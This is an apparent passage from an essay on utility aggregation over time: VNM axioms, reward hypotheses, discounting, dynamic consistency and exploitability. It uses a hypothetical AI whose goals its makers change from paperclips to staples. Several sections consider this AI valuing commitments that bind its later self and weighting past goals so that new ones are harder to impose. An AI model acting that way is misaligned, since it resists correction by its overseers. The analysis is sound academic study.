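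This is true of the person with logarithmic utility. Committing to five gambles is worth 7.519 to them, less than the 7.601 of five sure payments. Committing to six gambles is worth 7.810, more than the 7.784 of six sure payments.

It isn't true of someone with the utility function u(x) = −exp(−0.002x), which also rises with money. The expected utility of n gambles is −((1 + e⁻²)/2)ⁿ, or about −0.568ⁿ, so each gamble is worth about $283, however many there are. A hundred gambles are worth about $28,300 to this person, less than the $40,000 from a hundred sure payments.

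The inference fails because a bad result can become less likely without mattering less. For this person, n sure payments have a utility of about −0.449ⁿ. Losing all n gambles has a utility of −1 and a probability of 0.5ⁿ, so it contributes −0.5ⁿ to the expectation. That is already worse than −0.449ⁿ for every n, before we count any other losses.

Megiddo also understates the risk. He gives the standard deviation of the total as $250√n, but each gamble pays $500 more or $500 less than its average, so the correct figure is $500√n. After 100 gambles, $40,000 is two standard deviations below the average, not four, and the chance of ending up with less is about 2% rather than about 1 in 30,000.

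In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Samuelson called this reasoning a fallacy of large numbers. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth he might reach. Then he would refuse the hundredth bet however the first 99 had gone, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same argument, he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

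The condition about wealth is essential. For Megiddo's gamble, the exponential function meets it but the logarithmic function doesn't, because only with exponential utility do past winnings have no effect on how a person values the next gamble. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) describes critics who think it wrong-headed to turn down a long series of good bets out of faith in expected utility theory. But the theory doesn't always advise turning them down, since the person with logarithmic utility maximises expected utility while refusing one gamble and accepting six.

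### What it takes to get a sum

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, work out which conditions must be added to the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms for utility to be a sum over steps. They treat whole trajectories as outcomes. For example, a walker takes an upper or a lower path to a bridge, then goes through the woods or along the river. Under the VNM axioms alone, she can rank the four walks in any order. She might prefer the woods after the upper path and the river after the lower one, so she would have to remember how she reached the bridge.

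Their weakest extra condition, memorylessness, rules this out. If she prefers the woods to the river from the bridge onwards, she must prefer them whichever way she came. The utility of a first step t followed by a continuation τ then has the form:

u(t, then τ) = r(t) + m(t) · u(τ)

Here r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier on everything that follows. The proof uses the fact that a VNM utility function is unique except for the choice of unit and zero. The walker ranks continuations the same way before and after the step, so her two utility functions for them can differ only by a shift, r(t), and a stretch, m(t).

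To see the multiplier's effect, suppose the upper path has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 1/2, because it is tiring and halves the value of the rest of the walk. The lower path has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1. On their own, the woods are worth 10 and the river 8.

| | Then the river | Then the woods |
|---|---|---|
| Upper path | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| Lower path | 1 + 8 = 9 | 1 + 10 = 11 |

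When the walker considers each stretch by itself, she prefers the upper path to the lower one and the woods to the river. But she prefers the lower path and the river together (9) to the upper path and the woods together (7).

Additivity is a stronger condition, and it makes every multiplier equal to 1. Roughly, memorylessness means that her past doesn't change the direction of her preferences about the future, and additivity means that it doesn't change their strength either. We can measure that strength with lotteries. Suppose she tosses a coin, continuing her walk on heads and going home to a treat on tails. She can have the woods instead of the river on heads if she gives up 1.5 utils of treat on tails. After the lower path she accepts, because the woods are worth 2 utils more than the river. After the upper path they are worth only 1 more, so she refuses. Under additivity, she would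 make the same choice after either path.

The strongest condition is path-obliviousness, which means that only the start and end of a walk matter. All routes from the same starting point to the bridge are then equally good. Each point has a number, and the utility of a walk is the end point's number minus the starting point's, like the height gained on a climb. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that chess and tennis fit this condition, while figure skating and diving don't.

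Goldstein's aggregate can violate even memorylessness. In his example, the AI has already made 500 paperclips and scores switching to staples at 2750 and keeping its utility function at 1000, so it switches. If it had already made 5000, switching would score (5000 + 5000)/2 = 5000 and keeping would score 5500, so it would not switch. The two possible futures are the same in both cases. The AI's choice changes because the staple self gives no value to paperclips, so creating that self halves the value of all the paperclips already made.

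Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest putting more of the past into the state when preferences depend on it, and that works here. If the state records the number of paperclips, the aggregate becomes a plain sum. Before the switch, each paperclip adds 1 util. The switch subtracts 0.5 utils for each existing paperclip, and each staple adds 5. For the original case, this gives 500 − 250 + 2500 = 2750. These rewards don't match either self's preferences, since neither self minds the switch itself.

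### Rewards that depend only on the latest step

Bowling and colleagues ask the same question about the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which holds that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected total of some reward. They observe that the VNM axioms are enough if rewards can depend on the whole past. The reward for a step is then the history's utility with the step minus its utility without it, as in Megiddo's conditional utility. But calculating this reward could require perfect memory, so they look for one that depends only on the agent's latest observation and action.

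For this they add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take a step t, two continuations A and B, and a number γ between 0 and 1 that belongs to t. The agent must be indifferent between these lotteries:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B alone with probability γ/(1 + γ)
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A alone with probability γ/(1 + γ)

If γ is 1, the agent doesn't care which of two equally likely histories t delays. In general, putting t in front of A and B multiplies the difference in their utilities by γ. The walker's upper path has a γ of ½. With the woods as A and the river as B, the first lottery is worth ⅔ × 7 + ⅓ × 8 and the second is worth ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 10. Both come to about 7.33.

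Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when their utility function has the reward-and-multiplier form with multipliers γ no greater than 1. Requiring every γ to be 1 gives additivity, while allowing any positive γ gives memorylessness. A γ of 0 represents a step after which nothing matters, such as the end of a game. The original memorylessness condition excludes such steps, but Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) restate it in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* to allow them.

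Some simple goals fail the fifth axiom. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and should turn left in one and right in the other, in either order. If the reward for a turn depends only on the room and the direction, then "left, right" can beat "left, left" only if turning right earns more in the second room. But "right, left" can beat "right, right" only if turning left earns more there. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe a 2021 result by Abel and others that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, at least one way of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. They also point out that the positive result of Bowling and colleagues relies on one of several reasonable sets of assumptions about how to compare policies.

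Other goals violate the VNM axioms themselves. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between another 0 and 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it picks whichever number it didn't get, so that its total is always 1. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and say that adding information to the state overcomes it. That would let the agent carry out its plan, but a penalty for variance also breaks independence. Suppose the score is the average minus four times the variance. A sure 1 then beats a sure 0. If each is mixed evenly with a sure 0, the first becomes an even chance of 1 or 0, which scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5. The second is still a sure 0, which scores 0, so the preference has reversed. An agent can dislike risk without violating independence if it maximises the expectation of a curved function of the total, as Megiddo's logarithmic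 person does.

Such an agent needs to track its running total. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) develops methods that add a record of this kind to the state. Abel and Ho note that these methods can serve goals such as keeping the total within a range.

A limit on an average also violates independence. Suppose a taxi must maximise its fares while using, on average, no more energy than it generates. Option A earns 2 and breaks even on energy, and option B earns 5 but runs an energy deficit of 1, so only A is allowed. If either option is mixed evenly with an idle day that earns nothing and generates a surplus of 1, the mixture is allowed. The mixture with B earns 2.5 on average and the one with A earns 1, so the taxi prefers the mixture with B even though it must choose A over B.

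A designer might instead want safety to take absolute priority. This violates continuity, because no gain in reward can justify even a tiny increase in the chance of a disaster. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* shows that an agent with such preferences can still add up rewards step by step, but each reward has to be a list of numbers. The agent compares the safety totals first and considers the next total only to break ties.

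### When a fixed discount is not enough

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which the multiplier has to vary. An agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Pitis assigns utilities to several routes, and the last column shows what a fixed discount of 0.9 would make of them:

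| Route | Assigned utility | With a fixed discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| Middle path, jumping to low at once | 80 | 80 |
| Middle path for one step, then jumping | 70 | 70 |
| High path, jumping down to low at once | 70 | 70 |
| High path for one step, then jumping down | 60 | 60 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |

The routes that end on the low path determine the rewards. With a fixed discount γ, one more step on the middle path lowers the utility from 80 to 70, so its reward is 70 − 80γ. One more step on the high path lowers the utility from 70 to 60, so its reward is 60 − 70γ. The middle reward is larger by 10(1 − γ). Staying on a path forever is worth its reward divided by (1 − γ), so staying on the middle path is worth 10 more than staying on the high path for any γ, although the agent is supposed to prefer the high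 path by 50.

The assigned utilities are coherent. They can be added up step by step if each step on the high path adds 25 and halves the utility of what follows, and each step on the middle path adds nothing and multiplies what follows by 0.875. Pitis shows that they satisfy the VNM axioms and three further conditions, including dynamic consistency.

In his framework, a multiplier can exceed 1. Suppose the high path's multiplier is 1.2, but the agent slips down to the middle path half the time and then jumps to the low one. The value v of trying to stay on the high path satisfies v = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5v + 0.5 × 80), so v = 182.5. Staying on the high path forever would give an infinite total, but the probability of doing so is zero.

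A fixed discount does less damage than the table suggests if the agent always acts optimally. Pitis proves that for any discount below 1, some reward function gives the best policy its true value. The errors appear when the agent compares suboptimal policies, as real agents often have to. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) also derives rewards and variable discounts from the VNM axioms and dynamic consistency, but applies the independence axiom only to chances that nature settles before a plan begins. Pitis's 2023 impossibility result about combining objectives with different discounts also depends on dynamic consistency.

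### Lives of different lengths

Adding and averaging utility over steps can rank options differently when a choice affects the number of steps. Schwarz (2024), in *Aggregating utility across time*, compares a long life of eleven stages, each worth 1, with a short life of one stage worth 10. The long life has the higher total, 11 to 10. If we subtract 2 from the utility of every stage, the totals become −11 and 8, and the short life has the higher total.

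Subtracting a constant from a VNM utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents, but subtracting one from every step's reward takes 22 from the long life and only 2 from the short one. The theorem for additive preferences avoids this problem because it fixes the zero, so that a reward of 0 always means the step is exactly as good as no step at all. Only the unit of reward can change. If histories never end and the discount is fixed, the choice of zero doesn't matter, because subtracting a constant from every reward lowers every total by the same amount. With a constant of 2 and a discount of 0.9, that amount is 20.

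Fixing the zero point of the utility scale doesn't answer Schwarz's other objection, which is that enough barely tolerable stages will add up to more utility than a short life, however good that life is. He finds it perfectly rational to prefer the short and happy life, and the VNM axioms allow this preference, since they let an agent rank whole lives in any order.

Averages don't depend on where the zero is set, but they also give odd results. A long life with every stage at −10 has a better average than a life with a single stage at −11. Schwarz also considers a life of six stages at 10. Adding one miserable stage at −5 lowers the average to 7.86, while adding three decent stages at 3 lowers it further, to 7.67. Ending the life after the sixth stage would keep the average at 10. An agent that maximises the average therefore has a reason to cut its life short whenever the remaining stages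 are worse than average, even if they are worth living.

Averaging over selves can have a similar effect, which is sweetening in reverse. If two selves rate a history at 10 and a third would rate it at 3, the average falls from 10 to 7.67 when the third self comes into existence. The agent then has a reason to prevent that self from existing, even if the first two don't care whether it exists.

Both the total and the average satisfy the VNM axioms, because each gives every life one number. Schwarz would rather assign utilities to whole sequences of stages without breaking the sequences down. Since the agent's preferences can change along the way, he uses the ones it has when it makes its first choice. The agent then treats its later choices as circumstances to predict, much like another person's choices.

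### Recursive rules

An agent can calculate an expected sum recursively, as the reward for the present step plus the expected value of the rest. This gives the same result as taking one expectation over complete histories, because addition and multiplication by a constant can be done before or after averaging without changing the answer. The order usually does matter for other operations, such as taking a square root.

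For example, an agent might hold a ticket that pays 0 or 100 on Wednesday, depending on a fair coin. On Tuesday, the agent values an uncertain prospect at its mean. On Monday, it takes the square roots of the possible Tuesday values, averages them and squares the result.

- If someone tosses the coin on Monday night, the ticket will be worth either 0 or 100 on Tuesday. On Monday it is worth (½ × 0 + ½ × 10)² = 25.
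- If someone tosses the coin on Tuesday night, the ticket will be worth 50 on Tuesday whatever happens. On Monday it is worth (√50)² = 50.

Each day's rule satisfies all four axioms. Tuesday's rule maximises expected money, and Monday's rule maximises the expected square root of Tuesday's value. But both tickets offer the same even chance of the same two payments, so any utility function over histories of payments gives them the same expected utility. So no such function represents an agent that values one ticket at 25 and the other at 50.

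Including the time of the toss in the history doesn't make the agent's utility an expected utility. Suppose the Tuesday toss pays 100 with probability p. The ticket's value on Tuesday is 100p, so its utility on Monday is 10√p. An expected utility would rise linearly from 0 to 10 as p goes from 0 to 1, so it would be 5 at p = ½, but 10√p is about 7.07. The outcome would have to include the odds that the agent still faced on Tuesday, just as Garrabrant's couple would have to record the chance of a job in California.

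*Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) develops a general theory of agents that care about when uncertainty resolves. The prizes in an early lottery can be later lotteries, and the agent need not treat a two-stage lottery as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall odds. In effect, the theory drops Reduction between dates. The agent in the example would pay to put off learning the result. If we swap its two rules, the early toss is worth 50 and the late one 25, so it would pay to learn sooner. If it uses the square-root rule on both days, both tickets are worth 25 and a single utility function fits again.

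Economists often use the rule (E[Xˢ])^(1/s), where X is the later value and 1 − s measures aversion to risk. *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (2026) calls this the Kreps–Porteus case. Setting s = 1 gives the mean, and s = ½ gives the square-root rule.

Such rules are attractive because they separate two attitudes that an expected sum ties together. If an agent maximises the expected sum of the square roots of its daily spending, the same curve determines how much it dislikes gambling and how much it dislikes uneven spending from day to day. A recursive rule can use a different curve for each, but the agent then usually cares about the timing of news. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2019) report in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk* that no existing model combines this separation with consistency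 over time and indifference to timing in every case, though they find conditions under which one model does so for investment choices.

Agents with recursive preferences can still plan. Kreps and Porteus extended their theory to sequences of decisions in *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (1979). *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds a running record of the past, which could represent a habit. Its axioms require a complete, transitive and continuous ranking at each date, and consistency between dates.

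Goldstein's formula takes a single expectation over complete states, so it is not recursive in this sense. An AI that follows it is indifferent to whether it learns today or tomorrow that its makers will change its goals, unless it can act on the news.

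## Checking whether preferences stay consistent over time

An agent can satisfy all four VNM axioms every day and still pay on Tuesday to undo what it paid for on Monday, because the axioms don't require dynamic consistency. An agent is dynamically consistent if its present preferences about a later choice match the ones it will have when it makes that choice. Goldstein's aggregating agent can fail this condition because, in his worked example, the later agent gives its past utility function no weight.

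### Two coherent rankings that conflict

Suppose engineers have scheduled a change to an AI's goals. Until noon, its utility function assigns 1 util to each paperclip. From noon, it will assign 1 util to each staple instead, whatever the AI does. In the morning, the AI aggregates the two functions with equal weights, so it values a paperclip and a staple at half a util each. In the afternoon, it gives no weight to the paperclip function because that function is in the past, so it values only staples.

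In the evening the AI will receive either X, which is 100 clips, or Y, which is 60 staples.

| | X (100 clips) | Y (60 staples) |
|---|---|---|
| Morning AI | 50 | 30 |
| Afternoon AI | 0 | 60 |

Each row comes from a single utility function, so the AI is coherent at both times. But it prefers X in the morning and Y in the afternoon, even though it has learned nothing new.

A trader can profit from this. Suppose the AI starts with a claim to Y and a small stock of clips and staples. In the morning the trader offers to swap Y for X in return for one clip. The AI accepts, because the swap gains 20 utils and the clip is worth only half a util. In the afternoon the trader offers to swap X back for Y in return for one staple, and the AI accepts again. It ends the day with Y, but with one clip and one staple fewer than it started with. By both the morning and the afternoon function, it is 1 util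 worse off than if it had refused both trades.

Aggregation does make such conflicts rarer. A plain clip maximiser would prefer X in the morning however many staples Y contained, but the aggregating AI prefers X only if Y contains fewer than 100. In Goldstein's own example, where each staple is worth 10 utils, the earlier AI values a staple at 5 utils and a clip at 0.5. It disagrees with the later AI only when making one staple means giving up more than ten clips. Sweetening a new function therefore also brings the earlier AI's plans closer to the later AI's choices.

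### What foresight changes

The AI fell for the trades because it didn't consider what it would do in the afternoon. This is an odd mistake for an aggregating agent, which already has to know its future utility function to give it weight. It can use the same knowledge to predict its own behaviour.

If it does, it will see that accepting X leads to the second trade, which leaves it with Y but without a clip and a staple. The morning AI values that outcome at 29. Refusing leads to Y with nothing missing, which it values at 30, so it refuses.

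*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) describes two strategies for people who expect to abandon their own plans. They can treat their future disobedience as a constraint, like a limited budget, and choose among the plans they will actually follow. The AI does this when it refuses the first trade. They can also precommit by removing the later options or attaching a penalty to them. The paper opens with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks his companions to tie him up and ignore him if he begs for release.

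The morning AI would give up as many as 40 clips for an unbreakable commitment to X, because the commitment is worth 20 utils to it and each clip is worth half a util. A plain clip maximiser would give up as many as 100. The commitment has to be unbreakable because the afternoon AI would give up as many as 60 staples to escape it. An agent that wants to bind its later self might also consider rewriting its own decision rule, which matters for corrigibility.

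Foresight prevents the circular trade but not every avoidable loss. Suppose the AI can choose freely between X and Y in the afternoon, and in the morning someone offers to commit it to X for 10 clips and a staple. The morning AI values the commitment at 50 − 5.5 = 44.5. It correctly predicts that it would otherwise choose Y, which it values at 30, so it buys. Yet it could have had X for nothing by waiting and choosing X in the afternoon, and both the morning and afternoon functions rank the free X above the one it paid for.

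### When the conflict disappears

The conflict disappears if every self combines the same components with the same weights. The afternoon AI would then still value a clip at half a util and prefer X by 50 to 30, so nobody could sell Y back to it.

This also works when the agent is uncertain, provided that it uses one utility function over complete histories and changes its probabilities only by learning from evidence. The expected utility of a plan is then the average of the expected utilities the agent would assign to it after each thing it might learn. If changing a later choice would raise expected utility as judged at that time, it also raises the whole plan's expected utility as judged today. The choices in the best plan will therefore still look best when the agent comes to make them.

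Preferences can still reverse over time when the components stay the same but their weights change. Suppose Aneri has joined the police but hasn't yet come to love rules. She compares a post with some autonomy, which her present self rates at 10 and her later self will rate at 4, with a strict post, which her present self rates at 5 and her later self will rate at 10. If each self gives its own ratings a weight of 0.7 and the other's a weight of 0.3, she now prefers the post with autonomy by 8.2 to 6.5, but will later prefer the strict post by 8.5 to 5.8. Pettigrew uses a similar case to show that his theory allows such reversals whenever people favour their present selves.

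Pettigrew thinks the only principled way to keep the weights constant is to give every self the same weight, and he has two objections to that. People may feel alienated from decisions that count their distant selves as much as the self who is deciding. Equal weights can also favour giving in to a bad situation over improving it. Suppose a campaigner can make her society less oppressive, which her past, present and future selves would all rate at 4. Or she can learn to love her society as it is, which her past and present selves rate at 2 but her converted future self would rate at 9. Equal weights favour conversion, by an average of 4.33 to 4, and Pettigrew finds this result intolerable.

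Constant weights would also make an AI's goals harder to change, which is why Goldstein drops past utility functions. Suppose an AI gives equal weight to every self in its history. After its goal changes from clips to staples, at 10 utils per staple, it will mostly make staples, because a staple is worth 5 utils to it and a clip half a util. But if its makers then change its goal to tacks, at 5 utils per tack, a staple is worth 10/3 utils and a tack only 5/3. The AI will keep making staples unless it can make more than twice as many tacks. Each new function has to assign values high enough to outweigh all the old ones. Giving past functions no weight avoids this problem but removes the guarantee that the AI will follow its earlier plans.

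### Discounting without a change of goals

Preferences can reverse even when an agent's goals stay the same, if the agent discounts the future. Strotz considers a person who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over time and faces no risk. The value of a plan is the sum of the utilities at each moment, each multiplied by a discount weight. He distinguishes weights that depend on the calendar date from weights that depend on how far away the date is. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, or may care less about it because it is months away. Only the second kind of weight changes as the day approaches.

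Strotz shows that when the weight on each date depends on how far away it is, a person who keeps reconsidering will stick to the original plan only if the weights shrink by the same proportion at every step. In 1956, the division of goods between 1957 and 1958 depends on the ratio of the weight for one year ahead to the weight for two years ahead. In 1957, it depends on the ratio of the weight for the present to the weight for one year ahead. The two decisions agree if these ratios are equal. For every such pair to agree, the weights have to be 1, k, k², k³ and so on.

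An average of two such sequences doesn't have this form:

| Steps ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component with a discount of 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Component with a discount of 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Average | 1 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.427 |

The average falls by 30% at the first step, 24% at the second and 19% at the third. The impatient component shrinks faster than the patient one, so the patient one makes up most of the average in the distant future.

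Suppose an agent with these average weights can have 10 utils at step 1 or 14 at step 2. At step 0, it values these options at 7 and 7.42, so it prefers to wait for the 14. At step 1, it values them at 10 and 9.8, so it prefers the 10. Neither component has changed its ranking, since the patient one always prefers to wait and the impatient one never does. If the agent doesn't foresee its change of mind, a trader can take 0.4 utils from it at step 0 for swapping the 10 for the 14, and another 0.1 at step 1 for swapping back.

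The same agent will also overspend. Suppose it has 100 units to divide among steps 0, 1 and 2, and its utility at each step is the logarithm of what it consumes. It plans to divide the units in proportion to the weights, consuming 44.8, 31.4 and 23.8. At step 1 it has 55.2 left and divides it again, now in the proportion 1 to 0.7, so it consumes 32.4 and leaves 22.7. Strotz calls someone who doesn't notice this pattern a spendthrift.

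### An impossibility theorem

No choice of constant weights can solve this problem. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves this for agents with several objectives. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action, while a non-Markovian reward can also depend on the past.

His example is a procrastinator who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount of 0.5 per day. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount of 0.9. The agent adds the two objectives together:

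| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play forever | 1.00 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis assumes that each objective on its own satisfies the VNM axioms and dynamic consistency, and he requires four things of the combined preferences:

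- They satisfy the VNM axioms.
- They are dynamically consistent.
- They meet Harsanyi's condition of Pareto indifference.
- They exist for any set of valid objectives, and each objective makes some difference to them.

No combination meets all these conditions if the agent's preferences about the future don't depend on the past and there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two. The proof combines Harsanyi's theorem, which requires the combined value to be a weighted sum of the objectives, with dynamic consistency, which requires the value of a plan to equal a reward for the present step plus a discount times the value of the rest.

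If two future plans differ only in how much play they contain, postponing both by a day halves the difference between them for the play objective, so it has to halve the difference in the weighted sum too. The combined discount must therefore be 0.5. If the plans differ only in how much work they contain, the same reasoning shows that the combined discount must be 0.9. It can't be both, but this contradiction wouldn't arise if all the objectives had the same discount.

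Pitis allows negative weights in the proof so that it covers an aggregate that goes against a sociopath's preferences. He leaves open whether an objectively correct discount exists, which a designer could impose on all the preferences to remove the conflict between them.

His remedy is to let the weights depend on the past. Each day, the agent multiplies the weight of each objective by that objective's own discount. After one day, play has weight 0.5 and work has weight 0.9. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the agent starts work, as it planned. It needs to store only one extra number for each objective.

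This makes the agent consistent by binding it to its first plan. Pitis thinks that is a strong argument against using dynamic consistency to settle long-term policy, because preferences change and people shouldn't have to carry out the preferences of their ancestors. He suggests a compromise he calls historical discounting, in which the agent takes a share η of its weights from the past at each step and the rest from its current preferences. The agent follows its first plan forever if η is 1 and starts afresh at every step if η is 0.

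To test this, he supposes that the procrastinator's taste for play changes over ten steps into a taste for playing once every ten steps:

| η | What the agent does | Value by the first step's standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then once every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then once every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.105 |
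| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With η at 0.9, the first planner gets 97% of the best possible value, and the later preferences still take over in the end.

Goldstein's later agent gives its old function no weight, like an agent with η at 0. If the AI with the clips and staples used an η of 0.9 after noon, and the two functions had the same discount, the clip function's weight would start at 0.5 and fall to 0.45 after one step, 0.41 after two and 0.36 after three. The AI would still prefer X after two steps but would prefer Y from the third. It would depart from its earlier plans gradually, and its makers would have to wait for the new goal to take effect.

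### Groups with different discounts

Economists have found the same problem in groups. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine a household of two, Constantine and Patience, who share everything they consume and maximise the sum of their utilities. His discount factor is 0.5 per day and hers is 0.8. Ten utils each today are worth 20 to the pair, and 15 each tomorrow are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are a day later, the totals are 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and 15 × (0.5² + 0.8²) = 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15.

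Jackson and Yariv prove that if the members of a group discount the future at different rates, any method of combining their utilities that respects unanimous preferences must be time inconsistent, unless it follows just one member. This holds even for methods that don't add utilities. For weighted sums, the inconsistency is always a bias towards the present. They also ran laboratory experiments in which one person chose for others with different discount rates. Three quarters of the choosers showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were time consistent. Jackson and Yariv suggest that individuals could behave inconsistently for the same reason, since a single person may have several motives with different discount rates.

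Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the theorem depends on a further assumption, time invariance. A group's preferences are time invariant if they stay the same when the decision and all the options are moved by the same number of days. Without this assumption, a group can be consistent. Suppose Constantine and Patience have equal weights today and weights of 0.5 and 0.8 tomorrow. Tomorrow, they will assign a value of 13 to getting 10 utils immediately and 13.35 to getting 15 utils a day later, so they will wait, as they planned.

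The drawback is that they treat similar choices differently on different days. Today they prefer 10 utils now to 15 a day later, but tomorrow, offered a similar choice, they will prefer to wait for the 15. An observer can't predict their choice without knowing when they began their plan. This is Pitis's remedy again, except that they use the date instead of the stored numbers.

### Whether a changing agent is irrational

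Inconsistency over time counts against an aggregating agent only if it is irrational. Strotz sees "nothing patently irrational" in someone who struggles with their own later preferences, as long as they take the struggle into account. Others think something must be wrong with an agent that a trader can exploit.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed used exploitability to criticise Derek Parfit's defence of discounting. Parfit held that people may reasonably care less about their distant future selves because they have weaker psychological connections to them. Ahmed points out that these connections fade quickly at first, then slowly. You will soon forget scratching your nose, but you may remember for years when a friend's baby was due. Parfit's discounting therefore gets less steep with distance, as it does when you average discounting at 0.9 and at 0.5. Ahmed adds that a rational person discounts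 in the same way from every date. Someone whose discounting has both features will reverse their preferences as time passes, so a trader can exploit them, and Ahmed concludes that they are irrational.

Pettigrew answers that people needn't discount in the same way from every date. If Alice's first child is born on 1 September, she may be more strongly connected to her next-day self then than on an ordinary day in March. But he concedes that someone whose days are all alike would discount in the same way each day and would be exploitable. He therefore has to deny that anyone who is exploitable is irrational. His own theory also depends on this denial, because someone who always gives extra weight to their present self is exploitable for the same reason.

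In his example, he prefers a ticket for the musical *Hamilton* in the morning and one for *In the Heights* in the afternoon. He pays to get the first ticket and then pays again to exchange it. He makes several points in his defence:

- He has no reason to expect that anyone will make him this particular pair of offers.
- Constant preferences wouldn't always serve him better. If he preferred *In the Heights* all day and had to make a final choice in the morning, he would pick the ticket that his actual morning self likes less.
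- The trades don't reveal a hidden inconsistency. Everyone already knows that his morning and afternoon preferences conflict, and the question is whether the conflict is irrational.

The first point is weak when other people know about the change in advance, because they have an incentive to arrange the offers. The second is the most important. Pettigrew supports it with a comparison to incoherent beliefs. Suppose he is 90% confident that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40% confident that Andi is under six feet tall. He will pay £9 for a bet that pays £10 if Andi is under five feet, and accept £4 in return for promising to pay £10 if Andi is under six feet. He loses at least £5 whatever Andi's height. Some coherent set of beliefs would do better on average over the possible bets, whatever Andi's height, though no other beliefs would do better in every bet.

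That argument requires a single utility function to score the results of the bets. When preferences change, the morning and afternoon functions score the results differently, so no similar argument shows that constant preferences would be better.

This argument is persuasive about having preferences that change, but less so about the trades themselves. The AI that lost a clip and a staple was worse off by both of its functions, so we can say it traded badly without taking a neutral standpoint. But it could have avoided that loss with the same preferences and some foresight, so the fault was in its planning. The case where the AI gave up 10 clips and a staple for a commitment is harder, because it did so with full foresight. That loss is more like the legal fees two people pay because they can't trust each other.

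An AI that starts with Y and has Y again after two trades may not be back where it started, since an agent might care about its trading history. *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* raises this problem for arguments that use sequences of choices to defend the VNM axioms. These arguments require the same outcome to occur at several points in a sequence, which may be impossible if an outcome includes everything the agent cares about. The essay suggests testing decision rules on agents that care only about something simple, such as money. The clips and staples example meets this condition because each function only counts items.

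The philosopher Brian Hedden rejects the demand for consistency over time because he thinks rationality constrains only the attitudes an agent has at one time. On his view, rationality does not require the morning AI's preferences to agree with the afternoon AI's, just as it does not require two flatmates' preferences to agree. If one flatmate pays an engineer to turn the heating up and the other pays to turn it down, the engineer profits, but neither flatmate is irrational.

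*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* makes the related argument that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has. The afternoon AI would not be failing in this way when it gives up X, because it no longer cares about clips. But the morning AI still cares about clips, and it can see that a commitment that requires little of it would get it more of them. So even if rationality applies only at a single time, it can give the morning AI a reason to bind its later self.

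### Planning as one agent

When an agent's preferences change over time, its earlier and later selves can also miss gains they both want if they act separately. Suppose an AI wants clips on Monday and staples on Tuesday. Each day it can make 10 of the item it currently wants, or 8 of each. If it makes only the item it wants each day, it ends up with 10 clips and 10 staples, but making both items on both days would give it 16 of each.

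| Monday | Tuesday | Clips | Staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips only | Staples only | 10 | 10 |
| Mixed | Staples only | 8 | 18 |
| Mixed | Mixed | 16 | 16 |

A plain maximiser makes only what it wants each day and ends up with 10 of each. Both selves would prefer 16 of each, which the agent would get by using the mixed mode on both days. An agent that aggregates in Goldstein's way uses the mixed mode on Monday, because it gives staples half the weight. On Tuesday it gives clips no weight and makes only staples, so the total is 8 clips and 18 staples. Monday's self gives up two clips to benefit Tuesday's self and gets nothing in return.

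The AI could get 16 of each by making a plan on Monday and keeping to it. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* argues that agents whose tastes change can reduce their exposure to exploitation by not revising their plans. Garrabrant's married couple likewise stick to their plan when they refuse to pay a penny to move to Boston.

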